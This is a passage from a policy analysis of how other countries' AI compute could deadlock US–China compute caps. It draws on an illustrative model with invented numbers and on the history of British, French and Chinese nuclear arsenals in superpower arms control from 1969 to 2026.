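Two values of the ratio of third holdings to the cap help show how talks could get stuck. At the stopping ratio, the two parties refuse to cut further on their own. At the joining ratio, third holders would accept limits themselves. The model that follows is an original illustration with invented numbers and isn't based on any government's policy.

Suppose third holders have 500 units in total and the cap applies to the United States and China separately. The two countries stop cutting when third holdings reach one-third of the cap. The third holders will join once their holdings reach one-half of it.

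- The lowest cap that the parties accept is 500 ÷ 1/3 = 1,500 units.
- The highest cap at which outsiders join is 500 ÷ 1/2 = 1,000 units.

The parties stop cutting at 1,500, but the outsiders won't join until the cap falls to 1,000. Neither side moves, even though everyone might prefer less compute. This happens whenever the joining ratio is higher than the stopping ratio. If the outsiders were willing to join at one-quarter, they would sign when the cap fell to 2,000, before the parties reached their floor.

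Growth in the outsiders' compute can end the deadlock or make it worse. If the cap stays at 1,500 units and the outsiders grow to 750, the ratio of their compute to the cap reaches one-half and they should be willing to join. At 3.3-fold growth a year, this takes about four months. But parties that insist on their stopping ratio will want a cap of 2,250 once the outsiders have 750 units. That returns the ratio to one-third and gives the outsiders a reason to keep waiting. The cap then rises as fast as the outsiders' stock and no longer limits much.

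The stopping ratio describes only what the parties would do on their own. They might accept 1,000 units if the outsiders signed at the same time and promised to stay at 500. The outsiders would then have to trust a promised reduction, and governments with small stocks may insist that the large holders cut first. Washington and Beijing could also try to lower the joining ratio by offering outsiders benefits such as access to American and Chinese data centres.

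The floor depends more on which third countries the parties count than on the exact stopping ratio. With the latest shares and a stopping ratio of one-third, counting all third countries together puts the floor at 54% of today's world stock for each party. The United States could then cut its stock by only a quarter, and China could expand its stock more than fivefold. If the parties counted only India, the floor would be 4.8%, so the United States could cut by 93% and China by about half. Counting all third countries instead of only India makes the floor eleven times as high, whereas moving the stopping ratio from one-half to one-quarter would only double it. If some other country turned out to hold 5% of the world stock, the floor would be 15%, which is above China's present stock.

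Nobody has negotiated over compute in a way that would reveal either ratio. The closest evidence is how the nuclear powers treated each other's smaller arsenals.

### Stocks, clusters and training runs

The ratios fit a cap on chip stocks best, because both sides can then compare totals. The floor rises with the outsiders' holdings, and a party that has scrapped its chips can't replace them quickly.

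Under a cap on cluster size, the largest cluster that an outsider runs matters more than outsiders' total compute, so a single project could be enough to pass the cap. If Saudi Arabia's Humain put its planned first 45,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster, that cluster would be four and a half times the ceiling that Miotti and colleagues propose, though less than half of Aguirre's. At the lower ceiling, a Saudi company could legally run a faster cluster than any American one, even with some 29 million H100-equivalents in the United States. Washington would still have its lead in total compute, spread over many small clusters, so it might not see this as a reason to stop cutting.

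A cap on training runs lets the parties keep their chips, so they can keep a compute margin over outsiders at almost any threshold. Suppose an outsider starts a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the run would take about nine and a half months. A party with 1 million spare H100-equivalents could do the same run in about a month, so it could start eight months after the outsider and still finish first. It would have to detect the outsider's run in time, and finishing first would not protect it if the system was dangerous to everyone.

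Futility arguments, by contrast, apply to a limit as strict as MIRI's from the start, because so many outsiders could afford the chips to break it. The limit only works if those outsiders accept it or others can stop them. Keeping chips as a reserve against outsiders also has a drawback, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A party that abandoned the agreement could use its chips to move towards superintelligence quickly. If the parties had dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

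### A deal that binds mainly one side

The examples so far assume that both parties accept limits. Scher and Thiergart end their 2024 report with three short fictional scenarios. In one, the limits fall almost entirely on the United States. An American company, working with its government, develops a system in early 2026 that can automate almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other state manages to steal the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to build far more capable AI, and threatens war if development continues. To avoid a conflict that might become nuclear, the two sides agree to let China check that American AI development is moving slowly. Since China has few chips, most of the monitoring is in the United States. In return for its consent, China might also get a share of the economic gains or access to the previous generation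 of American models.

Scher and Thiergart present this as a plausible story, not their main forecast, and early 2026 has passed without such a threat or deal. The story is still useful because it shows what happens when one party has most of the compute. Inspectors can cover 80% of the world's chips by working in one country. Scher and Thiergart argue elsewhere in the report that concentrated compute makes verification easier because fewer governments must take part.

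But under a one-sided deal, China becomes the nearest outsider, and MIRI's 2025 paper estimates that it could catch up in only about six months. The United States would soon want to end the deal unless China also slowed down or lacked the chips to go further. The stopping ratio gives a rough idea of how deep an American cut could go. Suppose the United States has 80 units of compute, China has 10, and third countries have 10. If Washington stops cutting when China's compute reaches one-third of its own, it could cut to 30 units. If it also counted the compute in third countries, it would stop at 60.

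In the story, Washington accepts limits because the alternative is war, so it might accept a smaller margin than it would in ordinary talks. It agrees only to develop AI more slowly, and it keeps its chips and could resume at full speed if China or anyone else came too close. Third countries don't appear in the story, although many of them would have as much reason as China to fear the American system, and nothing would stop them from building their own.

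Scher and Thiergart also consider a world without a deal. If export controls on chips and very strong security around trained models preserved the American lead, the US government could control the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least in the short term, without worrying about its development elsewhere. MIRI's 2025 paper instead calls for a halt that includes every country. A large lead in chips protects against outsiders only while building a dangerous system takes more compute than they have, and that may stop being true before the halt MIRI wants is over.

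## British and French nuclear arsenals in the US–Soviet talks, 1969–1991

The United States and the Soviet Union began arms talks in 1969. Britain and France had nuclear weapons throughout but took no part in the talks. The Soviet Union argued that it faced three Western arsenals and deserved something in return for the two that no treaty limited. In *Arms Control and British and French Nuclear Forces*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Schroeder (1987) found this demand for "compensation" in virtually every US–Soviet negotiation up to early 1987.

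The Soviet government counted British and French nuclear weapons together with American ones because the three countries were allies. Britain relied on American missiles, and Soviet officials seem to have doubted that London would ever act against Washington's wishes. This reasoning fitted France less well, since France had left NATO's integrated military command in 1966 and its leaders had built their own force because they didn't believe the United States would risk its own territory to defend France. But French missiles also pointed at the Soviet Union, and Moscow wanted what it called "equal security" against all three arsenals together.

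### The 1972 statement on allied submarines

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) stalled early over which weapons to count. According to Russian Life (2007), Soviet negotiators wanted to include any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. That would have covered American bombers on aircraft carriers and at European bases, but not the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. The Americans wanted to count only intercontinental weapons, because their bombers in Europe were there to offset those Soviet missiles.

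The Interim Agreement of 26 May 1972 did not cover the bombers. For five years, it barred both sides from building new silos for intercontinental missiles and capped their missile launchers on submarines. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Each side had to retire older launchers to reach its limit.

Nine days before the Interim Agreement was signed, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov made a unilateral statement about allied submarines. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty documents, *Interim Agreement* (1972), includes the statement and the American reply. Semenov said that the Soviet Union accepted a total of 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies, including 41 American submarines with 656 launchers. That left nine submarines and 144 launchers for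 the allies. Britain had four submarines with 16 missiles each, so the remaining five submarines and 80 launchers were presumably meant for France.

Semenov added that if the allies exceeded the number of submarines they had in service or under construction on the day of signature, the Soviet Union would have the right to add the same number to its own fleet. The United States had not agreed to this. He also said that the higher Soviet ceiling made up for only part of the American advantage in submarine deployment, and that later talks should deal with American submarine bases abroad.

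Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied on 24 May that the United States "does not accept the validity of the considerations" in the statement. Both sides repeated their positions on 26 May, and their leaders signed the agreement the same day. The Soviet Union could leave the matter open because either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events put its supreme interests at risk. It could readily have cited a large allied build-up as such an event, so it had a remedy even without American consent to a quota for Britain and France.

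### Andropov's offer

The demand became much more prominent in the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which formally opened in Geneva in November 1981. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO planned to respond by deploying 572 American missiles in Europe from December 1983 unless the talks succeeded. President Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would scrap its intermediate-range missiles and the United States would not deploy any.

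Yuri Andropov, who had just become Soviet leader, made a counter-offer in a speech on 21 December 1982, printed as *Sixtieth Anniversary of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1983). He proposed that the Soviet Union keep as many missiles in Europe as Britain and France had there, "and not a single one more". If the British and French later reduced their numbers, the Soviet Union would cut its own by the same amount. The offer depended on the Americans deploying nothing. Andropov gave no total, but the figure usually given is 162, made up of 64 missiles on Britain's four submarines and 98 for France.

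Time's *Andropov formalizes an offer, but the U.S. and its allies say no* reported that the three Western governments turned the offer down. Lord Belstead, a British Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords the next day that the offer was "bogus" because it traded Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles against British and French strategic weapons, which belonged in a separate set of talks (Hansard, 1982). It would also have left the Soviet Union with a monopoly on land-based intermediate-range missiles in Europe, aimed at non-nuclear countries as well as at Britain and France.

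In the Commons on the same day, Foreign Secretary Francis Pym added that the talks were about parity between the United States and the Soviet Union and covered only land-based missiles. Denis Healey, his Labour opponent, pointed out that the government was about to spend £10 billion on American Trident missiles to influence Soviet policy. He claimed that the new force would have as much destructive power as all the SS-20s combined, and asked how the government could then expect Moscow to ignore it (Hansard, 1982). Pym did not really answer. The British view didn't change, and in 1983 Margaret Thatcher wrote to Andropov that British strategic forces "can have no place" in the Geneva talks (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, *MT letter to Andropov*).

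Washington objected that Andropov's formula would leave the Soviet Union with 162 missiles in the disputed class and the United States with none. American negotiators said in early 1983 that they could accept a limit above zero, but only if it was equal for both superpowers and made no allowance for other countries' forces. France probably had a more basic objection than the details of the offer. Its force existed so that French security would not depend on American decisions, and a US–Soviet treaty that assigned the force a value would have undermined that independence.

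Counting missiles also favoured the side with more warheads on each one. The 162 SS-20s would have carried three warheads each, or 486 in total. Britain's 64 Polaris missiles had two each after a refit that began in 1982, so matching them missile for missile would have given the Soviet Union 192 warheads against Britain's 128. Andropov later responded to this criticism by offering equality in warheads as well, according to Time's *Andropov plays a clever but ambiguous card in the missile game*, but he still wanted the British and French forces counted. In a statement circulated by the United Nations, the Soviet Union asked by what right the West wanted it "left disarmed" before British and French missiles, and said it "never will agree" to this.

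The first American missiles arrived at the end of 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

### Gorbachev drops the demand

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and at first kept a milder form of the demand to count British and French missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* describes a Soviet proposal from that autumn under which the SS-20 force would shrink to the combined British and French total, while the United States could keep 100 cruise missiles in Europe during a first stage. Moscow was no longer using the allied arsenals to argue that the United States should have no such missiles there.

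Gorbachev gave up the rest of the demand over British and French forces in two steps. At the Reykjavík summit in October 1986, he and Reagan agreed in principle to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, which would have left the Soviet Union with none there to match those forces. But the offer was part of a package that also covered strategic weapons and missile defence, and the two sides failed to agree on the package. On 28 February 1987, Gorbachev separated the intermediate-range missiles from the other issues, including the British and French forces. Schroeder dates the end of the demand to this announcement, but notes that Moscow reserved the right to raise it again in later negotiations.

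Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, anywhere in the world. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Soviet Union had 441 SS-20s deployed, with 1,323 warheads, and about 110 older SS-4s. The treaty required it to eliminate all of them. Britain and France gave up nothing, and Britain went ahead with Trident.

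Gorbachev's main reason seems to have been the Pershing II, an American ballistic missile deployed in West Germany from 1983. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021) write in *The INF Treaty of 1987* that it could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes and that the Soviet Union had no defence against it. They quote Gorbachev's memoirs, in which he describes the treaty as removing "a pistol held to our head". Britain and France were adding to their forces in these years, but neither had a weapon that frightened Soviet leaders as much.

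### START I and the Trident exemption

The INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles but only a small part of the two arsenals. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed on 31 July 1991, made much larger cuts. Each side then had about 10,000 strategic warheads, and START I limited each to 6,000 "accountable" warheads on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. For this count, the treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber. Bombers counted for fewer warheads than they could carry, so the actual arsenals could be somewhat larger than 6,000.

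These limits did not cover British and French forces. Moscow had proposed the same ceiling of 6,000 in the autumn of 1985, in the package that still matched SS-20s to the British and French total. Even then, it sought compensation for those forces in the intermediate-range part of the deal rather than a higher strategic ceiling for itself.

An agreement between two parties can fail if one of them gives its weapons to an ally. START I therefore had a non-circumvention clause, which barred both parties from taking on international obligations that conflicted with the treaty and from giving third parties the missiles and bombers it limited. A commission of the two governments would discuss any doubtful cases.

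Taken alone, this would have stopped the United States from supplying Trident missiles to Britain. So the clause exempted "patterns of cooperation" between a party and a third state that already existed when the parties signed. The 2010 New START treaty repeated this exemption in Article XIII, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. The exemption doesn't name Britain, but the US–British relationship was the reason for it. It set no limit on the number of warheads that might result from the cooperation.

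That could have been a serious loophole. In 1987 Schroeder expected Trident to raise Britain's strategic warheads from 128 to as many as 512, because each of the 64 new missiles could carry eight. The Soviet Union agreed to cut its own forces while the United States was helping Britain expand, by up to fourfold, an arsenal Moscow had complained about since 1969.

### How large the allied arsenals were

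SALT I limited launchers and START I limited warheads, so no single measure works for all these agreements. For each agreement, the table compares British and French forces with the ceiling in the units it limited.

| Agreement or offer | What the ceiling counted | Ceiling for each superpower | British and French total | Ratio of that total to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers on submarines | 710 (US), 950 (USSR) | 144, as allowed for in the Soviet statement | 20% (US), 15% (USSR) |
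| Andropov's offer, 1982 | Intermediate-range missiles in Europe | 0 (US), 162 (USSR) | 162 | 100% (USSR) |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles, 500 to 5,500 km | 0 | Unlimited | None, since the ceiling is zero |
| START I, 1991, with allied forces as of 1987 | Strategic warheads | 6,000 | About 440 | 7% |
| START I, with Britain's Trident plan | Strategic warheads | 6,000 | About 825 | 14% |

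The figure of 440 adds Schroeder's count of 128 British warheads to the 313 weapons that the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* listed for France in December 1987. The French number covers missiles, aircraft and submarines and appears to count warheads, while the British number leaves out bombs for aircraft. Both are four years older than START I, and France was modernising its forces, so the real ratio in 1991 was probably above 7%. Even if it was twice that, at 14%, each superpower would have had seven times as many accountable warheads as Britain and France together.

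The 440 British and French warheads equaled a little over 4% of the roughly 10,000 strategic warheads that the United States and the Soviet Union each had before START I. The treaty's cuts alone raised that ratio by about two-thirds.

### Too small to matter, or a bargaining position

One explanation for the Soviet retreat is that the British and French forces were too small to justify refusing a good treaty. A country with 6,000 warheads can deter Britain, France and the United States at the same time, and another few hundred on the other side hardly change that. This explanation fits START I well, and it fits Moscow's decision to reserve the demand for later, when lower ceilings would make the allied forces more important. Some American analysts in the 1980s also expected those forces to become more important, arguing that nobody could call them insignificant once Britain and France had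 finished modernising them. Russia raised the issue again after New START.

But the size of the British and French arsenals can't explain when Moscow stopped insisting on counting them. They were no bigger in 1982, when Andropov insisted on it, than in 1987, when Gorbachev stopped, and by then their planned expansion was, if anything, closer. The INF Treaty is even harder to explain by ratios, because Moscow accepted zero missiles in a class where it had previously claimed one for each British and French missile.

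The other explanation is that the Soviet government used the demand to get something else. The journal article *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* describes the December 1982 offer as an attempt to keep the existing Soviet advantage in medium-range missiles. According to Brookings (2016), most analysts concluded that Moscow had little interest in a settlement during the first round of talks and hoped that public opposition in the five countries due to host the American missiles would stop the deployments. An offer to match two European arsenals sounded fair to a European audience. According to a news clipping in CIA files, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko repeated the offer on his first visit to Western Europe after Leonid Brezhnev's death and added one on shorter-range missiles. The demand lost much of its use once the deployments went ahead.

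But Soviet negotiators raised the issue for eighteen years, under four leaders, starting well before there were any Pershing IIs to keep out, so they probably did worry about the British and French missiles. The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Gorbachev gave up the demand because he wanted the American missiles gone and better relations with the West, and he could do so at little risk because the allied forces were small.

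The two explanations lead to different expectations for compute. If size is what matters, third countries would get in the way of cuts much sooner than Britain and France did. Together, third countries already hold about a quarter as much AI compute as the United States and almost twice as much as China. Even before any cuts, both ratios are above the 15% to 20% of 1972, the highest that Moscow accepted in a signed agreement.

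The result is very different if the parties count only India, which has 1.6% of the world's compute. India's compute would equal 7% of each party's cap, the START I ratio, if the cap were about 22% of today's world stock. The United States could then cut its compute by 70%. At a cap of about 12%, India would reach the Trident plan's 14%, and the United States could cut by 84%. China is already below both caps and wouldn't need to cut. Two rivals have lived with these ratios, so the ratio that would have stopped nuclear cuts was higher, but they don't show how much higher.

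The nuclear comparison may still understate how much other countries' compute would limit US–China cuts. A government with enough warheads to retaliate after an attack gains little from having more, so it can let others catch up a bit. Nobody has identified an amount of compute that is enough in the same way, at least as long as more chips mean more capable systems. A party to a compute cap might therefore want a wider margin over countries outside the agreement than the Soviet Union needed over Britain and France.

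If the Soviet demand was mainly a bargaining position, China is more likely than the United States to make a similar one, since it would probably count Europe and Japan on the American side. It could ask for credit for their chips and for the data centres that American companies own in the Gulf, much as the Soviet Union wanted to count American bombers stationed in Europe. It might drop the demand in return for something it wanted more, such as easier access to advanced chips. The amount of compute in third countries would then affect the concessions needed to reach a deal more than the depth of the cuts.

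A demand that a government eventually drops can still do a lot of damage in the meantime. A little over four years passed between Andropov's offer and Gorbachev's announcement of February 1987, and the British and French arsenals changed so slowly that the issue was much the same at the end. If third countries' compute doubled every year, it would grow about eighteenfold over the same length of time.

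## British, French and Chinese arsenals after New START

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and did not cover Britain or France. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Europe Faces Uncertainty as New START Ends* (2026) gives France 290 warheads and Britain 225, which together equal a third of that cap. Their combined total in 2010, when the treaty was signed, was probably no smaller, since both governments were reducing their forces in those years. The equivalent ratio under SALT I and START I was at most about a fifth, so Moscow accepted a higher one in 2010 than in either earlier agreement.

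The comparison somewhat overstates the ratio because it counts all British and French warheads, including spares, but only the US and Russian warheads that are kept ready for use. Still, the United States and Russia have never agreed on a lower ceiling.

### Who wanted whom at the table

In February 2012, shortly before he was elected president again, Vladimir Putin said that all nuclear powers should take part in any further disarmament. "We cannot disarm while other nuclear powers are increasing their arms," he told a group of experts, according to *Prospects of Engaging the United Kingdom and France in Nuclear Arms Control* (Arbatov, Acton and Dvorkin, 2014). Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control scholar, was at the meeting. Putin's description didn't fit Britain or France, which were cutting their arsenals unilaterally at the time.

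President Obama proposed in Berlin in June 2013 that the United States and Russia cut their deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, to roughly 1,000. Russia didn't take up the offer. By 2014, according to Arbatov and colleagues, Moscow wanted the next round of talks to include the other nuclear powers, while senior American officials wanted one more bilateral treaty first.

From 2019 the first Trump administration similarly demanded that China join the next agreement, but China refused. In 2021 the Biden administration and Russia extended New START for five years, the only extension the treaty allowed, without asking anything of other countries.

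Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, a year into the invasion of Ukraine. Before any return, he wanted to know how the two sides would account for the British and French arsenals, according to TASS's *Russia is adamant British, French nuclear arsenals must be counted* (2026). Russia and the United States said they would still observe the treaty's numerical limits.

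### The treaty runs out

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He asked nothing of Britain, France or China. *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (Xiaodon Liang, Arms Control Today, 2025) reported that his condition concerned American behaviour, such as preparations to put missile-defence interceptors in space. A Chinese spokesman praised the offer and again rejected Trump's call for China to join the talks. Trump called Putin's offer a "good idea" but never formally replied.

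On 3 February 2026, with the offer still open, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told reporters that talks about the future strategic balance had to cover British and French weapons. "Without this, further discussions will definitely be impossible," he said. So Moscow was prepared to hold its numbers steady without any commitment from London or Paris, but it would not negotiate a successor treaty that left out their weapons.

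New START expired two days later. On 6 February in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's under secretary for arms control, responded with two priorities for a new agreement: covering all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range tactical ones that New START left out, and addressing the rapid growth of China's stockpile. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, answered that China would not take part "at this stage", according to Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Shen also urged Washington to respond positively to the Russian offer.

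Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. Some experts cited by CFR think the United States could eventually deploy up to 3,500 strategic warheads and Russia up to 2,600. *New START Expiry* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, forecasts little expansion soon because both countries' new missile programmes are in trouble. Loading more warheads onto existing missiles would be quicker than deploying new ones.

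### Three presidents in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way summit between leaders of their countries in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated the 1985 declaration by Reagan and Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won. The joint statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Today, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable for the dialogue (Mint, *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*). Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told the Associated Press that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks (*Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*).

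Xi's published remarks omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. This could mean China is slightly more willing to negotiate, but the evidence is weak. On 16 October the Chinese foreign ministry had called the American demand unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Interfax's *Песков назвал необходимым обсуждение стратстабильности на возможной встрече Путина и Трампа*. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* describes deep cuts by the other two as still China's condition after the meeting.

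The declaration also did not call for Britain and France to join the dialogue, but Moscow hasn't dropped the idea. Peskov repeated the demand in October, and on 4 December Alexei Meshkov, a Russian senator and former ambassador to France, called it correct and fair, according to *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии* (Алешин, 2026), a report on the Russian state news site Vesti.

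### Why the smaller powers stay out

Chinese officials say that the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first because their arsenals are larger. Warhead estimates support the point about size. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the two countries hold about 83% of the warheads available for use, DW reported. The News (2026), also drawing on SIPRI, puts the American stockpile at around 3,700 warheads and the Russian one at around 4,400. SIPRI's estimate for China is 620, according to Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026), an Indian summary of the yearbook.

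But China is also expanding its arsenal quickly. US intelligence agencies expect it to have 1,500 warheads by 2035, according to RUSI. Insisting that others cut first gives China time to finish this expansion.

France's position resembles China's. In *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026), the French Foreign Ministry blamed Russia for the treaty's end and supported arms control "between the nuclear-weapon States with the largest nuclear arsenals", which excludes France. Some French officials privately told Acton, a physicist and arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, that they saw no role for their country in any reduction treaty short of one abolishing nuclear weapons, which they didn't think possible.

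Britain has been a little more accommodating. Foreign Secretary Margaret Beckett said in 2007 that Britain would willingly include its "1 percent of the world's nuclear weapons" in negotiations when that became useful, but no British government has said when that might be. Britain now has nearly 2%, or 225 of the 12,187 warheads that Kristensen and Korda (2026) count for SIPRI in *World nuclear forces*. Its share grew mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled so many of their warheads. RUSI calls reductions in the British and French arsenals a "non-starter" until Russia and the United States are ready to reduce theirs.

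Both European governments have since moved toward larger arsenals. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads in 2021, after previously planning to cut the stockpile to 180. On 2 March 2026 President Macron ordered the first increase in French warheads since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026). He didn't give the size of the increase and said France would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal, according to Anews' *Macron orders increase in nuclear warheads* (2026). He denied that France was joining an arms race.

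In 2014 Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general who had worked on Soviet strategic arms, suggested that Britain and France could approach the US–Russian process in two modest ways, by promising not to build up their arsenals and by sending out annual notifications about their forces. Macron's speech ruled out both for France. Any government that wants a margin over France's arsenal now has to guess how many warheads France has.

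### The deadlock in numbers

The nuclear record supplies rough values for the stopping and joining ratios, which the compute example had to invent.

| Third arsenal | Warheads | Share of New START's 1,550 | Share of a 1,000-warhead ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 225 | 15% | 23% |
| France | 290 | 19% | 29% |
| Britain and France together | 515 | 33% | 52% |
| China now | 620 | 40% | 62% |
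| China in 2035, on the US estimate | 1,500 | 97% | 150% |

In 2010 Russia accepted a ratio of 33% for Britain and France, and in 2013 it passed up one of 52%. If third countries' arsenals had been its only concern, its stopping ratio would lie between the two. If Washington applied that range to compute and counted all third countries together, it would stop after cutting between a quarter and a half of today's American stock. If it counted only India, it could cut more than 90%. Russia had other reasons to refuse Obama's 2013 offer, so its true ratio could be higher, though a government may want a wider margin in compute.

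The joining ratio is much higher, at least in public. Dvorkin summarised the smaller powers' usual position as being willing to negotiate once the United States and Russia had come down to comparable levels. In July 2020 Fu Cong, who then ran arms control at China's foreign ministry, said that China would gladly join if the Americans came down to its level, and made clear that he didn't expect them to. His condition implies a joining ratio of about one. Dvorkin thought Washington and Moscow could cut no further than a ceiling of around 1,000 warheads each. Britain and France would each still have less than a third as many, so the larger powers would stop cutting long before the smaller ones were willing to join. If India took the same view of compute, it would wait until the United States had given up about 98% of its chips.

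Trump has suggested that China might join cuts before reaching parity with the United States. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that he would love China to stop building, and that China had replied by asking whether he would cut 2,000 weapons. Cutting those from the American stockpile of about 3,700 would leave about 1,700. China has 620, so the joining ratio would be 36%. This is Trump's paraphrase of a private exchange, and Beijing hasn't confirmed it. He may also have meant the wider American total of more than 5,000, which includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. In that case the ratio would be about 20%.

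Trump's version matters for compute because China is in a similar position there. It has roughly 14% as much AI compute as the United States and about 17% as many stockpiled warheads. Beijing could argue, as it does about warheads, that the larger holder must cut first. If China refused to freeze its stock until it had 36% as much compute as the United States, the United States would first have to cut from about 29 million H100-equivalents to 11 million. The two countries might therefore repeat their nuclear disagreement over a compute cap before any third country became involved.

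### Whether third arsenals caused the stall

US–Russian arms control has had many other problems. Russia worries that American missile defences could intercept the missiles it had left after an American first strike, and in 2014 Arbatov named this as one of the obstacles that had stalled the dialogue. According to RUSI, accurate American conventional missiles can now threaten Russian nuclear forces that once only a nuclear weapon could destroy. Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Trump has said that arms talks might have to wait for the war to end.

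These explanations fit the dates better than one based on the British and French arsenals. Both countries were cutting their arsenals when Putin first made his demand, and France ordered its increase 25 days after New START expired. Fayet (2026), of the French Institute of International Relations, lists the weakening of arms control among the developments behind Macron's speech, along with Russia's threat to Europe and China's build-up. So part of the growth in third countries' arsenals resulted from the stall in arms control.

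Arbatov concluded in 2014 that even at 1,000 warheads each, the United States and Russia had no urgent military need to bring any third state into arms control except China. He thought China could catch up within ten to fifteen years through a crash build-up. Twelve years later, it hasn't caught up, but the growth of its arsenal now affects what the United States is willing to sign.

According to RUSI, three-way numbers are hard to settle because American planners have to consider Russia and China together, while each of those governments compares itself with the United States alone. By SIPRI's estimates, the United States has 3,700 warheads, and Russia and China have 5,020 combined. If the United States built up to 5,020, Russia would fall behind and China would face eight American warheads for each of its own instead of six, so no single level would satisfy all three. The same problem could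 arise under a compute cap if Washington insisted on matching China and its possible partners combined, because every chip added for that purpose would also widen its lead over China alone.

### A real worry or an excuse

There is a reasonable case that Russian officials are sincere in their concern about British and French arsenals. Putin raised the issue in 2012 and again when he suspended the treaty, and his spokesman and Russian senators were still raising it at the end of 2026. Britain and France agreed in 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely. RUSI points out that a Russian planner can't rule out allied weapons being used together with American ones, so even small allied forces look larger from Moscow.

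Meshkov wants to count American, British and French warheads together. On New START's terms, the West would then have 2,065 warheads (1,550 American and 515 European) to Russia's 1,550, or a third more. But in total stockpiled warheads, the three Western powers have 4,215 and Russia has about 4,400, because Russia has far more tactical weapons. DiNanno called that gap in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. Both governments want to count the category in which the other side is ahead, much as they did in 1969.

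Meshkov also claimed that the British and French arsenals grew while Russia and the United States were cutting. That is wrong for most of the past fifteen years, which makes the demand look more like a pretext. Moscow signed New START, extended it and offered to prolong its limits without asking for anything from London or Paris. In the early 2010s, Putin usually explained the modernisation of his nuclear forces as a response to American missile defence and conventional weapons. Arbatov and colleagues found only one speech, to students in January 2014, in which he said Russia needed nuclear weapons because other countries had them.

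The United States and China have also been inconsistent. Trump told the New York Times in January 2026 that he would like China in a treaty but "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". China held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 but then declined to continue them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

Russia has accepted limits near the present level but demanded that more countries join any deeper cuts. A government that worried about third arsenals only at low numbers would do this, but so would one that didn't want deeper cuts and needed a respectable reason to refuse them. Britain and France could test which explanation is more likely by offering something concrete, such as the promise not to build up that Dvorkin proposed, and seeing whether Russia changed its position. Neither country has made such an offer.

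### Freezing is easier than cutting

Whatever its motive, Russia has pressed its demand about British and French arsenals when discussing future reductions and dropped it when the proposal was a freeze. A cut reduces the two parties' lead over other countries, while a freeze preserves it and so gives them less reason to ask anything of those countries.

*From declaration to feasibility* (2026), from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), suggests a way to use this difference. The United States, Russia and China could each promise to keep no more than 700 missiles and bombers ready for use, which was New START's limit. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it fills all its launchers, so the promise wouldn't constrain it much. It wouldn't much constrain Britain or France either. No country would have to cut first.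 ECFR warns that the arrangement could become unstable without inspections.

Even a freeze works only if other countries' arsenals grow slowly. China is projected to expand its stockpile from 620 warheads to 1,500 by 2035, or about 10% a year. With American and Russian forces fixed at 1,550 deployed warheads each, that would take China's stockpile from 40% of either country's level to 97%. An American president could reasonably see such a freeze as a gradual cut in relative strength. Some officials in the Trump administration seem to have seen it that way, since the administration complained about China's growth while the Russian offer went unanswered. Even if other countries' compute only doubled every year, it would make the same relative gain in about fifteen months, so a US–China compute freeze could face this problem before the two governments had finished setting up inspections.

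## How a cap could move compute to other countries

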